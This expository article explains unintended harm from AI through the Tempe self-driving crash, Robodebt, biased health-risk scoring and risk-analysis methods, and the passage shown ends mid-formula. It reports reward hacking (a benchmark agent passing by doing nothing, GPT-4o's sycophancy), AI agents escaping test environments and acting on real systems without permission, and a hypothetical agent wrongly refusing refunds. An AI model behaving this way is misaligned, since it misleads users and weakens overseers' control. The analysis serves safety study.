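# Technological risk in AI applications: how defects, fragility, opacity and improper use cause unintended harm

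## What technological risk from AI means

Technological risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that an AI system will harm people without anyone intending it. The cause may be a fault in the system's algorithm, performance that breaks down when conditions change, opacity that prevents people from learning why the system behaved as it did, or use outside the system's purpose and limits. In an intentional threat, by contrast, a person, or on some accounts an AI system, aims at the harm or knowingly uses it as a means. The two require different safeguards. Guards and identity checks help against a saboteur, but they do nothing about a fault that a company's tests missed in its own product.

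### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (Fortune, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account of her death is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and it does not assign legal fault.

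The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sent data to software that steered, accelerated and braked along mapped routes. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was traveling at 44 mph. The NTSB used the car's log to reconstruct how the software classified her.

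| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
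| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a likely goal based on its label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. As a result, it never predicted that Herzberg's steady walk across the road would put her in front of the car. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label would have only partly solved the problem, because the software did not give people away from a crosswalk a goal of crossing. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's speed and direction, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

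The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than about 0.7 g or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. The software was designed to delay braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if that could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible. The car sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

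The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was a separate decision, made because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which makes the system look better than it is, but Thatcham Research, a British testing body, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it.

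The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The agency faulted Uber too, which had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and whose supervisors rarely watched the cabin camera recordings. People are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails, a weakness known as automation complacency, and Uber had no effective measure against it. The agency also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's thin oversight of such tests as factors.

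Nobody intended this death, and no single fault explains it. An alert operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and the Volvo's own automatic braking might have done the same. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software the company was running six months later labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and braked in time.

### Learned models and written rules

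A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the steps. The model's developers start with a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training data, such as street sensor recordings in which people have marked the cyclists. They choose an objective, a formula that scores how far the function's outputs are from the desired ones. Training then gradually adjusts the weights to improve the score. If f(x; w) is the output for an input x under the weights w, y is the desired output, and L is the penalty for the gap between them, the goal is to find values of w that make the average of L(f(x; w), y) small over the training examples.

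The features an image model detects come out of optimisation, and nobody specifies them by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that the model's first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

A model can do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on others, so developers hold some examples back as a test set and count the model's errors on them. A good result is evidence that the model works on similar cases, but much weaker evidence that it works on different ones. For example, a self-driving car's test set may not include anything like a woman walking a bicycle across a road at night.

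Faults are easier to locate in written rules than in learned software. An engineer can find the rule that held back Uber's brakes for one second and delete it. A learned classifier has no line that defines a bicycle, so the fault may lie in the data, the objective or the weights. Driving systems combine written rules with learned software, and the NTSB describes their development as reliant on machine learning. In Tempe, the system kept changing its classification of an object, and a written rule discarded the object's history each time, though either problem might have been tolerable alone.

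### Harm, hazard, risk and the four sources

Harm is damage to a human interest, such as life, health, liberty, money, privacy or fair treatment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. If a car that drives at 45 mph runs software that cannot anticipate a person crossing between crosswalks, that software is a hazard even when no one is on the road. A hazard can exist for a long time without causing harm. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg died there. Risk is the possibility of harm, described by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. "Threat" best suits cases where someone intends harm.

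Technological risk has four sources. An algorithmic defect is a fault in what an algorithm computes, is trained to achieve or has learned from its data, such as the Uber software's discarding of an object's track whenever the object's label changed. Poor robustness means that a system stops performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, as Uber's did when it encountered a pedestrian where its designers had not provided for one. Opacity means that people who need to know why a system behaved as it did cannot find out. It was slight in Tempe, where the log recorded every label to a tenth of a second, but not why the software produced it. Improper use is use or deployment outside a system's purpose or limits without intent to harm. Uber's operator was watching a television show, which was improper use because the system was safe to test, if at all, only with someone watching the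 road.

The word "misuse" often refers to improper use without harmful intent, but it can also refer to malicious use. When the NTSB writes that car makers are working to "reduce system misuse", it means drivers relying on automation more than they should. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in product-safety rules generally has this innocent sense too. In writing on AI policy, however, misuse usually means deliberate wrongdoing, such as using a system to commit fraud. A safety plan to "prevent misuse" may therefore not cover people who cause harm unintentionally because they are tired, hurried or badly trained. Using the terms "improper use" and "malicious use" instead avoids this ambiguity.

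Harm is unforeseen if nobody predicted it, and unforeseeable if nobody could have predicted it with the knowledge and tests available at the time. People who have to answer for a harm tend to treat the two as the same. The Tempe crash shows the difference. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. Uber had therefore foreseen the general hazard, yet its software made no provision for it. The exact sequence in which the software changed its labels and lost its tracks may well have surprised everyone. But it was hardly unforeseeable, since a test with a simulated pedestrian in the middle of a block could have exposed it, and the NTSB concluded that people crossing there "should be an anticipated safety risk" in any urban test.

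### Accident, misuse and structure

Much of the policy debate sorts AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accept both categories. Accident risks arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways, and misuse risks when people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. But they argue that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the system that failed or the person who abused it. They add structural risk, which comes from how a technology shapes the incentives around it and how existing incentives shape the technology.

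Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, so the railways raised the risk of war while running exactly as designed. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence if better data analysis let one state track another's missiles and submarines. The other state would then feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if nothing had malfunctioned and nobody had acted maliciously. To identify such risks, they propose asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. The accident view is adequate if a more careful engineer would have removed most of the risk, but the problem is structural if another engineer would have faced the same pressure and made the same choice.

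They apply this to Uber, saying that engineers turned off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors', at a time when the self-driving unit felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting it. They wrote in February 2019, nine months before the NTSB adopted its final report, which gives more technical reasons. It attributes the one-second delay to concern about false alarms, and the disabling of the Volvo system to radar interference and conflicting commands. Both accounts can be true, since a team under pressure may worry more about false alarms. But the evidence for the commercial motive is weaker than for the engineering one, and the investigators drew a lesson about Uber's "inadequate safety culture" rather than the market. Either way, structure is better understood as a reason why the four sources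 of technological risk go uncorrected than as a fifth source.

Krueger (2023), an AI-safety researcher, criticizes the usual division more sharply in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) He argues that "accident" suggests something unpredictable and so absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did, while "misuse" suggests that somebody set out to cause the disaster. He instead expects reckless deployment by somewhat selfish people who will trade a little of everybody's safety for a large personal gain. He thinks this happens by default with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless regulation prevents it.

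The replies under Krueger's post mostly dispute what the word "accident" implies. John Wentworth associates it with an obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which he takes to be the normal engineering sense. Rohin Shah notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no one in particular did wrong. Krueger agrees that this is a good point, but worries that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful. Steven Byrnes asks how else to distinguish a catastrophe that the people who switched on a system wanted from one they did not. Rob Bensinger also focuses on what the developers intend, and Krueger asks him whether "intend" covers only what they sought or also what they could predict. Formal definitions of intention are meant to settle this question.

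The critics have the better case about the word "accident", since the NTSB titled its document a "Highway Accident Report" and still harshly criticized Uber's conduct. But Krueger is right, and Byrnes came to agree, that dividing risks into only accidents and misuse leaves no obvious place for a company that sees a danger and goes ahead. "Unintended harm" is a safer term than "accident" because it leaves open whether somebody was careless.

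### What the large surveys count

The most prominent official classification, by Bengio and colleagues, also has three parts, but it divides the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use roughly matches the policy writers' "misuse". Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking, are those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI. This category is narrower than structural risk, which also includes the pressures on developers. Bengio and colleagues treat developers' haste as an obstacle to managing risk rather than a category of risk.

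Malfunctions come closest to technological risk, but there are two large differences. First, improper use has no heading of its own, and the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny is listed among the systemic risks, although a closely related failing mattered inside a single car in Tempe. Second, malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. A system that pursued a harmful aim of its own would be a malfunction from its developer's point of view, since the developer never wanted it, but an intentional threat if the criterion is whether anyone or anything aims at the harm.

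Published frameworks of AI risk cover intentional and unintentional harm about equally. The best available count comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 frameworks. Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of these risks by cause. They classed 35% of those as intentional and 35% as unintentional, while the other 30% had no clearly stated intent. The most common combination was a human intentionally causing harm after deployment (18%), followed by an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment (14%).

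Their definition of "intentional" is broader than the everyday one. It covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a side effect that a company foresaw and accepted would count, even if the company would have preferred to avoid it. Much of what Krueger calls negligence could therefore count as intentional.

The percentages also reflect how often frameworks list a type of risk, not how dangerous it is. A risk that twenty frameworks mention can be counted twenty times, and a framework that divides risks finely counts for more than one that groups them together. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, usually with a single coder, and they state that the database does not capture likelihood or severity. The equal shares show that people who write about AI risk list deliberate and inadvertent harm about equally often, but they don't indicate which of the two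 hurts more people.

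## Defining the system's purpose, limits and possible harms

Anyone evaluating an AI application should first write down what the system is for, the conditions it will work in, what counts as a failure and who could be harmed. Without this information, a claim such as "95% reliable" is meaningless, because nobody can tell what the system gets right 95% of the time, or under what conditions.

### What a reliability claim has to contain

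In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt to AI the methods engineers use to keep machines dependable. They argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while those conditions stay materially the same.

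How a test defines failure can determine its result. Pan and colleagues analyse tests of self-driving cars on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Companies had to report disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. These are easy to count, but they don't include dangerous driving when nobody takes over. Uber's car in Tempe, for example, would have recorded no disengagement while its operator was watching television. The count is also misleading without the distance driven. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies (224) but the fewest per thousand miles (0.083), while Zoox had 58, or 0.593 per thousand miles.

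An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by using tools or taking actions, so it needs a broader definition of failure. Pan and colleagues include wrong results and unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches. They count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but an agent that passed every case to a person would then get a perfect score, so the definition should also state which cases the agent must settle itself.

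### Who can be harmed

A list of the users of Uber's system would have left out Elaine Herzberg. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) start instead with everyone who has a stake in the system. They ask what each group values and restate each value as a loss, so "privacy" becomes "leak of private information".

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user has a direct stake, and the other people at the meetings have an indirect one because they rely on prompt notice of changes. In the paper's example, which involves no attacker, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

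A ready-made list of harms, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, helps at this stage. The taxonomy has 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels of severity. It rates incidents individually, so it misses harm that builds up across many incidents. For example, if a company wrongly keeps three dollars from each of a million people, each incident looks negligible even though the total loss is three million dollars.

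### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from a system's parts. According to *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012), engineers introduced it for weapons systems in 1949, and NASA later used it in the Apollo programme. The analyst lists the parts of the system, or the steps of a process, and writes down what each should do and how it could fail. Each way of failing gets its own row in a worksheet, with its cause, its effect, a warning sign and a safeguard. In Thomas's sample worksheet, dirt or corrosion can jam a valve shut, which cuts off the water and is catastrophic. The valve can also jam open, which only causes a false trip.

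Pan and colleagues fill in such rows for AI. An agent may take an unsafe action because its instructions are ambiguous or it has more permissions than it needs. One warning sign is an attempt to delete something. The safeguards include narrower permissions, human confirmation and a way to undo the action.

Many versions of FMEA also rank the rows. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe one in which analysts score severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and detection (D) from 1 to 10 and multiply them:

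Risk priority number = S × O × D

This gives a team an order in which to work, but failures with the same number can differ greatly in severity. If two failures are equally hard to detect, one with severity 10 and occurrence 1 gets the same number as one with severity 2 and occurrence 5, although the first may kill someone and the second may be a nuisance. D also has to rise as a failure gets harder to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the opposite scale, which would move hidden failures down the list.

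FMEA is simple and makes a team look at every part. But Thomas argues that teams using it examine failures one at a time, so they miss harm caused by a combination of failures. They also miss harm that occurs when nothing has failed, such as when the requirements were wrong from the start.

### Harm when every part works

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe interactions, including those between parts that all work as specified. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the problem with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched down. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, yet nobody put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the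 surface.

The method has four steps:

1. Name the losses, then the hazards, described for the whole system rather than for one part. Turn each hazard into a constraint. "Aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance".
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. It includes people and organisations as well as software.
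3. Take each command and ask when it could cause a hazard. The command may be missing when the system needs it, or present when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. If it lasts for a time, it may stop too soon or go on too long.
4. Work out why this might happen. A sensor may send false information, or an operator may have a mistaken picture of what the machine is doing.

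This approach suits AI because an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard (*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the approach's use on the most advanced AI systems as recent.

Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, write in their handbook that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. A study published three months before the handbook was less favorable. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to one system that brakes a car to avoid a collision. STPA missed eight of the 21 hazards that FMEA found, and FMEA missed a similar number of those that STPA found. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially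 for communication errors, but it has no step for ranking hazards. Neither method found any hazards from human error, perhaps because the system needs little human input. One case can't show which method is better in general, but it is a good reason to use both when the stakes justify the work.

Both methods take considerable work. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, and found that the methods could add useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The interviewees had only just heard the methods described, so their first impressions are better evidence of the obstacles than of how well either method works.

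### Four levels of failure

Analysts of an AI agent have to look beyond the model, and Pan and colleagues propose four levels of analysis. A component failure is a fault in a technical part, such as a wrong prediction or a broken database connection. An operating-loop failure occurs when the agent's cycle of gathering information, planning and acting goes wrong, for instance because the agent skips a check or retries endlessly. In a conduct failure, the agent breaks a rule about authority, honesty, privacy or safety. A network or governance failure arises from how several agents work together or how people oversee them. For example, agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, so a second agent may be a poor check on the first.

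A serious incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues cite recent cybersecurity tests in which AI agents escaped their test environments. An agent found a route to the outside network (component), continued after it should have stopped (loop) and affected real systems without permission (conduct), while the people running the test had weak oversight of it (governance).

The levels show where a failure appears, and the four sources of technological risk explain why it happens. Opacity has no level of its own, but poor records fit best under governance.

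### A refund agent

A hypothetical online shop sells household goods and uses an AI agent to answer customers who want refunds. A developer supplies the language model, a system that generates text. The shop, as the deployer, has trained the model further on old customer chats, written its instructions (the prompt) and connected it to tools that look up orders, issue refunds and pass a chat to staff.

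The agent's purpose is to settle refund requests under the shop's policy, which allows a refund if an item arrives broken, is missing, or is returned within 30 days of delivery.

The operating envelope limits the agent to serving logged-in customers who write in English about their own orders from this shop. The agent may refund up to $200 per order, only to the original payment method. Staff handle larger refunds, legal complaints and cases in which the facts are disputed. The envelope also lists the versions of the model, prompt, policy and tools.

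The agent fails if it pays a refund the policy forbids, refuses or underpays one the policy allows, acts before checking the order, misinforms the customer or reveals someone else's data. It also fails if it keeps a case that staff should handle, or hands over a routine one it could have settled. Any later estimate of its failure rate and costs depends on this list.

Customers can lose money or privacy, and so can people who never chat with the agent, such as someone whose card paid for a relative's order or whose address is on a gift. Staff may have to face customers who are angry about decisions the staff did not make.

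Mistakes like these are realistic. In the logs examined in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), one airline-service agent refunded more than its instructions authorised and another charged the wrong payment method.

Here are four rows of the shop's FMEA, one for each source of risk.

| Source and level | Way of failing | Cause | Effect | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic defect (component) | Agent refuses valid refunds | Training rewarded chats that ended without staff, and a firm refusal often ends a chat | Customers lose money the shop owes them | Staff reverse many refusals on appeal | Staff check a random sample of refusals |
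| Poor robustness (operating loop) | Agent pays one refund twice | Payment service slows down, and the agent retries when no confirmation arrives | Shop reclaims the money after the customer has spent it | Two payments for one item | Payment service rejects the second payment |
| Opacity (governance) | Staff cannot find out why the agent refused a refund | Log keeps only the final message | Customer cannot contest the refusal, and the error recurs | Staff cannot reconstruct a sample of old cases | Log keeps the order data, prompt version and tool calls |
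| Improper use (governance) | Agent applies the 30-day limit to a sister shop that allows 60 | Manager connects the second shop to clear a backlog | The sister shop's customers lose valid refunds | Unfamiliar order numbers in the log | Order tool rejects other shops' orders |

The fuller log would show what information the agent had, though not why the model produced a refusal from it.

STPA can add a hazard that is missing from these rows. Suppose the shop's fraud filter locks any account that gets two refunds on one order. A customer's order arrives with the lamp broken and a bulb missing. The agent correctly refunds the lamp on Monday and the bulb on Tuesday, and the filter locks the customer out, even though both systems followed their rules. An analyst who asks when the command "issue a refund" could lead to harm has a better chance of finding this hazard than one who asks how the agent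 or the filter could break.

A refund of $300 would be a conduct failure. The shop could tell the agent in its prompt never to exceed $200, but that only makes compliance likely. Doshi and colleagues propose using separate software to inspect each tool call and block any that break a rule. In a formal model of an agent and its tools, the rules prevented the violations they had specified, but they had not yet built the idea into a working product. Software can easily check a refund limit by comparing two numbers, but checking whether a lamp really arrived broken is much harder.

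### How the analysis goes wrong

Vague definitions are a common weakness. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because the description is supposed to explain what unsafe means. "The agent handles refunds badly" has the same flaw, whereas a tester can check whether "the agent refunds more than the customer paid."

A precise definition of success can still measure the wrong thing. The benchmark τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service and scores them mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. Sometimes the right outcome is no change, as when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how three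 models reached their successes on the same benchmark and found that between 27% and 78% of those successes involved a violation, such as breaking the company's policy or misinforming the customer. A language model did most of the judging, so the exact shares are uncertain.

An analysis can also omit groups of people. Cao and colleagues warn that an agent might demand extra proof of identity from some groups of users, which an average success rate would conceal. The refund agent's envelope covers only customers who write in English. That may be a reasonable limit, but the shop must still decide how other customers get refunds. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record any losses they deliberately exclude, which at least lets others challenge the choice.

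Finally, an analysis goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want the deployer to document every change to the model, prompt, policy or tools and retest whatever it affects. Some changes are easy to miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs safety analyses, and the hazards it identifies include governing instructions that change between runs and results that come from different model versions unnoticed. Staffing changes should be recorded too, since Uber's cars lost a second observer when the company cut its test crews.

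## Finding defects in the algorithm and its objective

A defect in an algorithm's written rules, training objective or learned patterns can be hard to notice because the software may still run without an error message and score well on its own tests. An analyst therefore has to compare the software's output with something independent, such as a case worked out by hand or a measure of the goal that was not used in training.

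### A rule that computes the wrong quantity

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme followed written rules and needed no machine learning. APRA, which regulates Australia's banks and insurers, says in its overview of the official inquiry, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), that the Department of Human Services built the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

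Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. The scheme therefore used income averaging, which spread the year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and lives on a benefit for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

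| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None | $150 |
| False overpayment | None | $450 |

The person reported every dollar correctly and owes nothing. Averaging produces a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850.

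The division is correct, since $26,000 over 26 fortnights is $1,000. The mistake is to treat that average as what the person earned in a particular fortnight. A test on people with the same pay all year would have shown no errors, but many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. An expert who studied the method for the inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that it was especially unsuited to students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

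Checking for this kind of defect takes little work. The analyst works out the correct answers for some cases by hand and compares them with the program's. The cases must vary in whatever the rule ignores, here the timing of earnings. A few sets of payslips from seasonal workers would have been enough to reveal the defect.

The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported when the Royal Commission published its findings in July 2023. It collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Commission also found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", in a passage that the Prime Minister of Australia quoted in his response.

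Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, critics had attacked the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, yet the government kept using averages alone for almost three more years. The inquiry heard that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that rested even partly on averaging. The defect was easy to find and people did find it, so after 2016 the government could hardly have called the harm unforeseen.

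### Cost in place of health

Developers cannot train a model directly on a goal such as health or helpfulness, so they choose a proxy, a quantity they can measure and expect to rise and fall with the goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how a proxy can fail even when a model predicts it well.

The researchers examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers had the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

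Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its label, the quantity it learned to predict, was the patient's medical cost in the coming year. Medical costs for Black patients were $1,801 a year lower than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Because Black patients received less care for the same illness, the algorithm gave them lower scores.

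The developer's own accuracy tests could easily have missed this. A risk score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

When Y is cost, the algorithm roughly meets this condition. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients cost $4,995. The algorithm does not meet it when Y is the number of chronic conditions.

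To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Share of group who are Black | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
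| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Since the rest of the training stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity. However, the illness model was worse at finding expensive patients.

Human review corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the patients with the most predicted illness had been picked at each score level.

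The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a Chicago Booth article, reports that the researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a label combining predicted cost with predicted illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

An analyst can apply the same check to other systems by finding a measure of the goal that the developers did not train on and seeing whether people with equal scores do equally well on it. The hypothetical shop's refund agent was trained with a reward for chats that ended without staff involvement. The shop's managers could ask staff to decide a sample of the same requests under the refund policy, then compare those decisions with the agent's. The check is much harder for outsiders because companies seldom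 release the necessary data.

### Reward hacking and the flattering chatbot

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure is meant to assess. A system can do this without intending to, and even a very crude one can do it, like the agent that passed airline-service tasks by doing nothing.

Training can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If a type of bad response scores highly, training will make it more common, whether or not the developers know about the flaw.

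OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of such a failure in 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

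OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A useful signal can do harm if it counts for too much in the reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer earns more, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up half, the flattering answer earns more, 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer has the higher total whenever user ratings make up more than a third of the reward.

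OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

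The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same evidence as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, collecting more ratings will not reveal the mistake. The testers' judgment was vaguer but more independent, and OpenAI now says it will block a release over such concerns even when the metrics look good. The evidence about the cause is weaker than in the hospital study, because OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the user ratings and calls its explanation an early assessment.

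### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying them as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned them cannot work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, then after this stage a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

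A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and later training should teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for an answer admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score that answer below one containing a hallucination.

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a model with probability p of answering a question correctly scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it declines. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score than declining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

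A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering is worth on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p/(1 − p) > k. Suppose the tester wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t. The right penalty is then

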